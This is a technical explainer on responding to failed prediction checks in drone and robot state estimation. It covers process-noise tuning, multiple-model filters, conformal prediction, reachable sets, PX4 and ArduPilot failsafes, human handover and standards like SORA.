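*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) calls an assumption safety-relevant if its violation usually coincides with a safety failure. Its extreme example of an assumption that is not safety-relevant is that sensors have no noise. If engineers prove a system safe only under that assumption, a monitor of it will raise an alarm almost all the time on a real robot.

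In tests on a simulated car that had to climb a hill, the better of two monitors was more reliable at detecting a broken assumption than at predicting danger. Each monitor estimated the probability that one assumption held. Given a random case where the assumption held and one where it did not, the better monitor gave the higher probability to the case where it held 99% of the time. Given a safe run and an unsafe one, it gave the higher probability to the safe run only 70% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%. Multiplying the two monitors' probabilities raised the 70% to 78%. For an underwater vehicle that followed a pipeline, the product achieved 82%, compared with 80% for the better single monitor.

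Assumption monitors also cover only the assumptions that someone has written down. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends recording which signal tests each monitored assumption, how often that signal updates and the threshold for a violation. It also warns that monitors can fail because of incomplete coverage, outdated information or wrong thresholds. If nobody considered that a payload might swing beneath the drone, no assumption monitor will test for it. The prediction check doesn't depend on a list of assumptions, so it will still register a miss if the swinging payload moves the drone more than 2.30 m from its predicted position.

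An engineer can use both kinds of monitor to narrow down the cause. If the predictions miss too often while every assumption monitor passes, either the filter's noise settings are wrong or an unlisted assumption has failed. Raising Q would remove the misses in both cases, so it cannot show which is the cause. Repeating the manoeuvre is more informative. Misses at the same point in every repeat suggest that the filter does not allow for that manoeuvre, while misses in only some repeats suggest that something changed between flights.

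## What the robot does when the check fails

When a one-second prediction fails the check, the drone is already somewhere its safety rule did not allow for. Suppose the simulated drone is flying towards the edge of its permitted area at 5 m/s when a faulty controller starts to accelerate it at 6.9 m/s². The drone leaves its prediction interval after 0.82 s, having covered 6.4 m and reached 10.6 m/s. Even if it immediately brakes at 6.9 m/s², it needs another 8.2 m to stop, so it comes to rest 14.6 m from where the fault began.

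A monitor that waits for several misses adds to this distance. The e-value monitor with a floor of 1 and a threshold of 3,600 needs six misses in a row, so at one check per second its alarm comes five seconds after the first miss. A drone that keeps manoeuvring at an average of 5 m/s covers 25 m in those five seconds.

A response to this check can make the rest of the flight safer but cannot undo the manoeuvre that caused the alarm. Protection during the first seconds has to come from margins set in advance, or from a monitor that reads the controller's commands before the drone carries them out. The right response depends on whether the filter, the controller or an outside force caused the intervals to miss the drone's position.

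### Raising the process noise

If Q is too small, an engineer can raise it after the flight, or software can raise it as soon as the alarm goes off. With the drone's nearly exact sensor, a larger Q hardly changes the estimates. A steady acceleration still shifts the one-second predictions by about 0.6 m for every m/s², so the interval's half-width has to grow enough to cover that error.

| Steady acceleration covered | Number in Q | Half-width | Hovering distance from an edge | Smallest square area |
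|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 m/s² | 1.5 | 2.3 m | 1.9 m | 5.2 m |
| 5.0 m/s² | 2.0 | 3.0 m | 2.5 m | 6.8 m |
| 6.9 m/s² | 2.7 | 4.1 m | 3.5 m | 9.4 m |
| 8.0 m/s² | 3.1 | 4.8 m | 4.0 m | 11.0 m |

The fourth column shows how far a hovering drone must stay from a single edge to satisfy the one-second safety rule. The last column gives the side length of the smallest square area in which it can satisfy the rule.

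An acceleration of 8 m/s² is slightly more than the M100 can reach in level flight at its maximum tilt, so covering it leaves some room for wind. But a drone hovering in the centre of a 10 m square would then violate its safety rule, because the filter would calculate only a 92% probability of it staying inside. Near a small obstacle, probability dilution can make the drone less cautious. In the earlier example of a drone heading straight for an obstacle, dilution lowers the calculated collision probability from 31% to 8%.

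The drone's controller plans each manoeuvre in advance, so the software could keep the 2.30 m half-width for planned accelerations of up to 3.8 m/s² and widen it only for larger ones. This would not help against gusts, because the controller does not plan the accelerations they cause.

Another option is to adapt Q automatically. Many adaptive filters scale Q until the size of recent innovations matches the size the filter predicts. For this drone, that would narrow intervals that are already too narrow. During steady braking at 5 m/s², the innovations are less than half the predicted size, so the software would divide Q by about 4.5. The half-width would shrink from 2.30 m to about 1.1 m while the predictions were off by 3 m. If a safety rule uses predictions one second ahead, Q has to be adapted using one-second prediction errors.

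### Switching between motion models

An estimator can run several motion models side by side instead of enlarging Q to cover everything that a constant-velocity model leaves out. An interacting multiple-model filter runs one Kalman filter per model. After each reading, it gives more weight to the models that predicted the reading well, then combines the filters' estimates.

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Risk Assessment of Non-Cooperative UAVs*, used this method to track a drone whose commands they did not know. Their filter had six models: constant velocity, constant acceleration and four constant turn rates. By default, each model had a 90% chance of still being the right one at the next step. At ten steps per second, a type of motion therefore lasts one second on average. The filter adjusted these chances according to the drone's estimated turn rate and its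 distance from no-fly zones.

The test used a real drone's path, recorded indoors by a motion-capture system, and simulated sensor readings along it. The drone circled clockwise, sped up along a nearly straight line and then circled counterclockwise, and each time the filter shifted weight to the matching model. Across 1,000 runs with different simulated noise, the median position error was 0.026 (presumably in metres). In at least three quarters of the runs, the combined filter was over 5% more accurate than each single-model filter. The comparison measured accuracy, not coverage, so it does not show whether the filter's one-second prediction regions were wide enough.

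Switching models also involves a delay, because the filter needs measurements from part of a manoeuvre before it can detect it. The constant-velocity model fails when hard braking begins, but switching to the constant-acceleration model causes another miss when the braking ends. Suppose a drone has been braking at 5 m/s² and has almost stopped. The constant-acceleration model predicts that it will reverse and be 2.5 m further back one second later. If the drone stops instead, its position will fall outside the predicted interval, which has the original half-width of 2.30 m.

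### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets an interval's width from past errors instead of from Q and R. For 95% coverage, the software uses the value that 95% of earlier prediction errors did not exceed. The errors can have any distribution, but the method assumes that new errors arise under the same conditions as the old ones. A failed check suggests that those conditions have changed.

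*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) weakens this assumption. The engineer states in advance how much the conditions may change, and the method widens the interval to match. One measure of change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most ε and the interval may miss with probability δ, the interval has to reach roughly the 1 − δ + ε quantile of the old errors. For δ = 0.10 and ε = 0.08, that is the 98th percentile.

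The method works only if ε is smaller than δ, because in the worst case all of the shifted probability consists of misses. This is a severe restriction for 95% intervals, because with Gaussian errors the total variation distance reaches 0.05 once the standard deviation has grown by about 11%. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with a simulated F-16 fighter whose height varies with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the design data and 4 feet in operation. For a single height reading, the distance is about 0.14. That would rule out a 95% or 90% interval, but the example permits a failure probability of 20%.

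Adaptive conformal prediction, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, requires no limit on the change. It corrects the level of the interval after every check:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target miss rate, and eₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. The interval at check t reaches the 1 − δₜ quantile of past errors, so a smaller δₜ means a wider interval. The step size γ sets how quickly the width changes in response to misses and hits.

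With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, each hit raises δₜ by 0.00025 and each miss lowers it by 0.00475, so one miss cancels nineteen hits. If δₜ starts at 0.05, eleven misses in a row push it below zero. The interval then has to be infinitely wide, which guarantees a hit at the next check.

The rule comes with a guarantee that holds for any sequence of errors. After T checks, the observed miss rate differs from δ by at most

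(max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where δ₁ is the starting value. With the settings above, this is 191/T. At one check per second, the limit is 32 percentage points after ten minutes and about 5 points after an hour. On a ten-minute flight, the guarantee therefore permits a miss rate of up to 37%. Raising γ to 0.05 tightens the ten-minute limit to about 3 points, but then two misses in a row are enough to make the interval infinite.

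The guarantee covers the long-run average, so it doesn't ensure that the next interval is wide enough. If a drone flies steadily 95% of the time and brakes hard for the other 5%, the rule can reach its target even if the position falls outside the interval every time the drone brakes. The rule would also narrow the drone's intervals in slow flight, where they are wider than necessary, until 5% of outcomes fell outside them. The next hard manoeuvre would then start with a narrower interval than the original filter had, losing some useful extra width.

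An engineer can prevent this narrowing by running the rule in the background and using the wider of the adaptive interval and the filter's own. The wider interval can't miss more often than the adaptive one, so the upper limit on the miss rate still holds.

### The racing-car experiments

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested adaptive conformal prediction on two simulated cars. One was an F1Tenth, a small model racing car, which drove through a square of corridors 1.5 m wide. It steered using 21 laser distance readings, and the tests removed some of these readings or added noise to them. The other car drove on a two-lane track. It had learned to drive there with one other vehicle, and the tests added as many as five.

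The monitor predicted each car's path for the next five time steps and calculated a safety margin, which was the smallest distance to any obstacle minus a safety distance. It raised an alarm if the lower end of the interval around this margin fell below zero. The intervals were for the margin, not a position, and the monitor had the exact positions of the car and the obstacles.

The first figure in each table cell is the share of real violations that the monitor predicted, and the second is the share of its alarms that were correct.

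| Method | Five laser readings missing | Strongest laser noise | Up to five other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without an interval | 48%, 100% | 79%, 97% | 82%, 71% |
| Conformal | 56%, 85% | 90%, 79% | 90%, 67% |
| Robust conformal | 45%, 87% | 63%, 87% | 77%, 71% |
| Adaptive conformal | 56%, 92% | 96%, 61% | 97%, 54% |
| Adaptive conformal with retraining | 94%, 76% | 98%, 79% | 98%, 59% |

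The adaptive method caught nearly all violations with added noise or more vehicles, but 39% of its alarms were false with added noise and 46% with more vehicles. With five readings missing, it caught no more violations than ordinary conformal prediction did. The large improvement there came from retraining the path predictor on cases where it had made large errors. For the laser-guided car, this took 2,000 to 4,000 passes through the saved data. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retraining can require a lot of computation, so it is better suited to the time between flights than to an emergency.

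Robust conformal prediction's coverage fell below the 90% target because, in every test, conditions changed more than the method permits. The adaptive method's measured coverage stayed within its theoretical limits.

However, the proof does not quite match the printed algorithm. The algorithm decides whether an error is a miss using a threshold calculated after that error was known. The alarm applies the same threshold to a new prediction, whose outcome won't be known for another five steps. The drone's monitor would have the same problem to a greater degree, because at 50 Hz each outcome arrives 50 samples late.

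### Limiting speed and acceleration

When the check fails, the drone can switch to gentle flight, provided the intervals are wide enough for that. With the published settings, they cover steady accelerations of up to 3.8 m/s². A somewhat lower limit is safer, because at 3.8 m/s² the average error reaches the edge of the interval and any disturbance can push it outside. At 3 m/s² the average error is 1.8 m, which leaves a margin of half a metre.

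Most autopilots can enforce such a limit. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot for drones, has settings for maximum horizontal speed and acceleration. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* uses them to calculate the nominal stopping distance:

stopping distance = v² / 2a

In this formula, v is the maximum speed and a the maximum acceleration, so a drone with a lower acceleration limit needs more distance to stop. From 10 m/s, it needs 7.2 m at 6.9 m/s², 13 m at 3.8 m/s² and 17 m at 3 m/s². To keep the same stopping distance when the limit drops from 6.9 to 3.8 m/s², the drone has to reduce its top speed by about a quarter.

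The limit adds little time to short flights. In flight C2, the drone moved 3.5 m and stopped, which takes at least 1.4 s at 6.9 m/s² and 1.9 s at 3.8 m/s².

A drone sometimes has to brake as hard as it can to avoid a collision, so the limit on commands should apply to planned manoeuvres, with a separate exception for emergencies. If the misses stop once the limit is in force, the drone's own manoeuvres probably caused them. Limiting commands does not stop wind from moving the drone, so if the misses continue, a gust or a fault is more likely.

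### Worst-case reachable sets

When the stated probabilities are no longer credible, the safety rule can use a reachable set instead. This set contains every position the robot could reach within a given time, provided that its acceleration and any disturbances stay within stated limits. It does not depend on Q.

If the simulated drone cannot accelerate at more than 6.9 m/s² in any direction, then after one second it will be within 3.45 m of where its current velocity would have taken it. The filter's velocity estimate can lag by up to 0.69 m/s, which adds 0.69 m. The reachable set is therefore a circle with a radius of about 4.1 m, the same as the half-width that Q needs to cover this acceleration. For two seconds ahead, the radius is about 15 m, because the effect of acceleration grows with the square of time. This makes reachable sets practical only over short horizons, unless the software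 also takes into account that the drone can brake.

The drone satisfies the safety rule if its whole reachable set lies inside the permitted area and violates it if the whole set lies outside. If the set crosses the boundary, the result is undetermined. *Real-Time Guaranteed Monitoring for a Drone Using Interval Analysis* (Besset, Dit Sandretto and Tillet, 2025) combines reachable sets with signal temporal logic (STL) and allows for undetermined results. After a failed check, the drone should treat these as violations.

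Calculating with worst-case errors can make the sets of possible positions larger than necessary. In *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty*, Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026) point out that subtracting the range 2 to 6 from itself gives −4 to 4 under the usual rules, although any quantity minus itself is zero. Their monitor gives each source of error its own symbol so that identical errors cancel. Every reading adds a symbol, so to keep its memory use constant, the monitor merges some of them into a slightly larger shape, called a zonotope, that still contains every possible position.

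The main example is an industrial robot that calculates its position from its measured acceleration and direction. Each acceleration reading can have a random error of up to 0.01 and a constant error of up to 0.005. If these figures are in m/s², the constant error alone can shift the calculated position by 9 m within a minute. The worst-case set of positions would correctly include this error, but it would also cover much of the factory. So worst-case sets remain useful only if the robot regularly measures its position. Any unmodelled bias in that measurement shifts the whole set.

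### Reachable sets from recorded motion

If nobody knows the worst-case limits, an engineer can estimate them from data. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on Spec*, did this for model ships in a laboratory pool:

1. They sent a vessel across the pool about 100 times with random commands and calculated the forces that their model of its motion did not explain.
2. They took the smallest and largest value of each unexplained force as its limits, separately for still water and waves.
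3. They simulated 1,500 paths with random forces between these limits and found the smallest ellipsoids that contained them.
4. They tested the ellipsoids on another 1,500 simulated paths.

The resulting sets covered the next 2.5 seconds. The test guaranteed that at most 2.6% to 4.5% of simulated paths would leave them, depending on the vessel's speed and the waves, so the sets are probabilistic rather than strictly worst-case.

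In the main experiment, a model tugboat had to detect a drillship on a possible collision course and turn away. One monitor used the sets to represent the drillship's possible positions, and another used only the centres of the sets, as a single predicted path. A third used the time until the two ships would be closest to each other. These are the combined results for head-on and crossing encounters, with and without waves:

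| Monitor | Encounters | Detected | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Single predicted path | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| Time to closest approach | 40 | 39 | 1 |

The difference between zero collisions and one could easily be chance. The comparison with the single path is more informative, because both monitors used the same predictions and only one allowed for uncertainty. In head-on encounters, the tugboat turned away about three seconds earlier on average with the sets than with the single path. In crossing encounters with waves, it turned 0.1 s later.

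Unlike the drone's sets, which described the drone itself, these sets described another vessel, and the monitor used them all the time rather than as a fallback. The monitor evaluated its rules only 1.4 times per second on average, compared with the drone's 50 samples per second, although Dietrich and colleagues expect that better software could speed it up.

The method also assumes that conditions do not change between data collection and use. The measured forces stayed within the assumed limits in 58 of 60 later trials with waves. But a failed prediction check is evidence that conditions have changed. Data-driven sets would be a good fallback for the drone only if the recordings included the hard manoeuvres and gusts that caused the misses.

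### Stopping without setting off new alarms

Hard braking is one of the manoeuvres that the filter predicts badly, so a stop can cause further misses even though it looks like the safest response. If the drone brakes from 5 m/s at 6.9 m/s², it stops after 0.72 s. The filter's predictions start to miss 0.82 s after braking begins, when the drone is already standing still, and keep missing for about 0.6 s. A monitor that treated these misses as new evidence could trigger a more drastic response, such as landing, even though the stop went as planned.

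The software should therefore hold the original alarm and exclude misses caused by the stop from the count until the drone has been still for at least a second. Before then, some predictions made during braking can't yet be checked. Braking at 3.8 m/s² or less avoids these misses, but the drone then needs at least 3.3 m to stop instead of 1.8 m. Close to a boundary, the shorter stop is better despite the extra misses.

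Once the drone hovers in calm air, the check passes again, but this shows only that the intervals are wide enough for hovering. If the software then clears the alarm and resumes the old flight plan, the next fast manoeuvre will cause the same misses, and the drone may repeatedly stop and restart. Before the drone continues, the software must lower the acceleration limit or widen the intervals, or a person must decide what to do.

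Hovering also requires a trustworthy position estimate. A miss caused by hard braking is no reason to doubt the current estimate, so the drone can still use it to stay in place. But if the estimate may be wrong, trying to hold position can move the drone in the wrong direction. If the drone lands without a position estimate, it drifts with the wind. In a 5 m/s wind, it could drift up to 100 m sideways while descending from 20 m at 1 m/s.

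### What PX4 and ArduPilot do

Drone autopilots already have automatic responses, called failsafes, to problems with the position estimate. In PX4, the position-loss failsafe on a multicopter can trigger when too much time has passed since the last measurement of horizontal position or speed, or when the filter's estimate of its horizontal error exceeds a threshold.

An overconfident filter can fail to set off the second trigger. If its error estimate is half as large as it should be, the failsafe responds only when the real error is about twice the intended limit.

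When the check fails while a pilot is steering in a mode that needs a position, PX4 switches to a mode that only holds altitude or, if the height is also unknown, to one that only keeps the drone stable. In an automatic flight, the drone tries to return to its starting point. If the position estimate is not good enough for that, it lands, and if there is no position estimate, it descends. For most failsafes, the drone first holds its position for a set time so that the operator can intervene.

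PX4 can also compare the positions from two satellite receivers. By default, it issues only a warning, and only if the positions differ by more than 5 m horizontally or 10 m vertically for two seconds in flight. A horizontal bias of 3 m would not trigger the warning.

Other settings help compensate for a delayed alarm. PX4's ordinary boundary failsafe responds only after the drone has crossed the boundary. Version 2.0 adds a second boundary inside the first, where the drone can stop or turn back. PX4 recommends separating the boundaries by at least v²/2a, plus an allowance for tailwind, position uncertainty and control delays. For a drone that flies at v = 10 m/s and brakes at a = 3.8 m/s², v²/2a is 13 m. If the drone also has to wait one second for a prediction to fail before responding, it covers another 10 m.

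ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, bases its failsafe on disagreement between sensors. Its *EKF Failsafe* describes three scores, for compass, position and velocity, where 0 means very trustworthy and 1 means very untrustworthy. EKF stands for extended Kalman filter, a version of the Kalman filter for non-linear motion. The failsafe triggers if any two scores stay above a threshold for one second. According to *EKF2 Estimation System*, which covers an older version of ArduPilot's filter, good sensors typically give scores below 0.3 in flight, and the filter rejects readings that score above 1.

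In automatic modes, ArduPilot lands multicopters by default, although the pilot can still tilt the drone to steer it. ArduPilot can also just report the failure or make the drone hover at constant altitude. QuadPlanes, which have both wings and lifting rotors, use a separate version of ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* with fixed responses. They land if they are flying on their rotors in an automatic mission, and hold altitude while the pilot steers in other rotor modes that need a position.

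Choosing the threshold involves the same compromise as choosing the number of permitted misses. ArduPilot warns that a threshold as low as 0.6 can make the drone land during aggressive manoeuvres, whereas a higher one lets it fly further off course before the failsafe responds. In one logged incident, interference, probably from a radio tower, corrupted the satellite readings, and the drone started to land soon after both the position and velocity scores passed 0.8.

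When ArduPilot's filter keeps rejecting satellite readings, it usually resets its position to the satellite position after about seven seconds. PX4 has two modes for this situation. The default mode is designed for satellite navigation that is generally reliable, and it resets to the satellite position if no other source of position is available. The other mode avoids such resets as long as the drone has another source of position or velocity, which is safer if someone is deliberately sending false signals. A reset can move the estimate by several metres at once, so a prediction check would report misses for about a second afterwards even if the new position is correct.

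None of these triggers compares an old prediction with a later estimate. They would probably not detect the simulated drone's problem, because these filters predict motion from measured acceleration. When the drone brakes, its accelerometer measures the braking, so the estimate remains consistent with the satellite readings. But the accelerometer can't measure future acceleration, so a current estimate that agrees with those readings does not show that a one-second prediction is reliable.

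### Handing over to a person

A human pilot can take over only if the warning leaves enough time to react. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) designed a warning for test pilots that is meant to come 0.25 s before an aircraft exceeds a safety limit. In their example, the pilot pushes the rudder fully one way and then the other, and the flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g.

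The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and compares it with states from simulated safe and unsafe flights. Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold so that the share of unsafe flights without a timely warning stays below a chosen limit, as it did in simulated tests. With 50 unsafe flights for calibration, the lowest limit the method can guarantee is 1/51, or about 2%. The guarantee applies to a real aircraft only if the aircraft's unknown properties are within the simulated range.

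When the check fails, a drone should slow down or hover before asking its operator for help, much as PX4 holds position before a failsafe action. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal, so a warning that short leaves almost no time to move the controls. The prediction check gives even less notice because its alarm comes after the interval has failed. If the operator then takes two seconds to understand the situation, a drone flying at 5 m/s travels 10 m in that time.

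### Safety standards

PX4's documentation links some of its failsafes to published standards and approval rules. PX4's two flight boundaries take their names from SORA, a risk-assessment framework that many countries use to approve complex drone operations. A drone that leaves its planned flight area must carry out a contingency procedure, such as holding or returning. If it also leaves the surrounding contingency volume, it must carry out an emergency procedure, typically ending the flight. According to the documentation, ASTM F3322-18, a standard for drone parachutes, also requires an external automatic trigger.

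These provisions cover what happens after a drone has left its area or failed in flight. They do not specify how wide its prediction intervals must be. They are only small parts of the two documents, so they do not show whether SORA, the ASTM standard or any other safety standard requires a check of earlier predictions.
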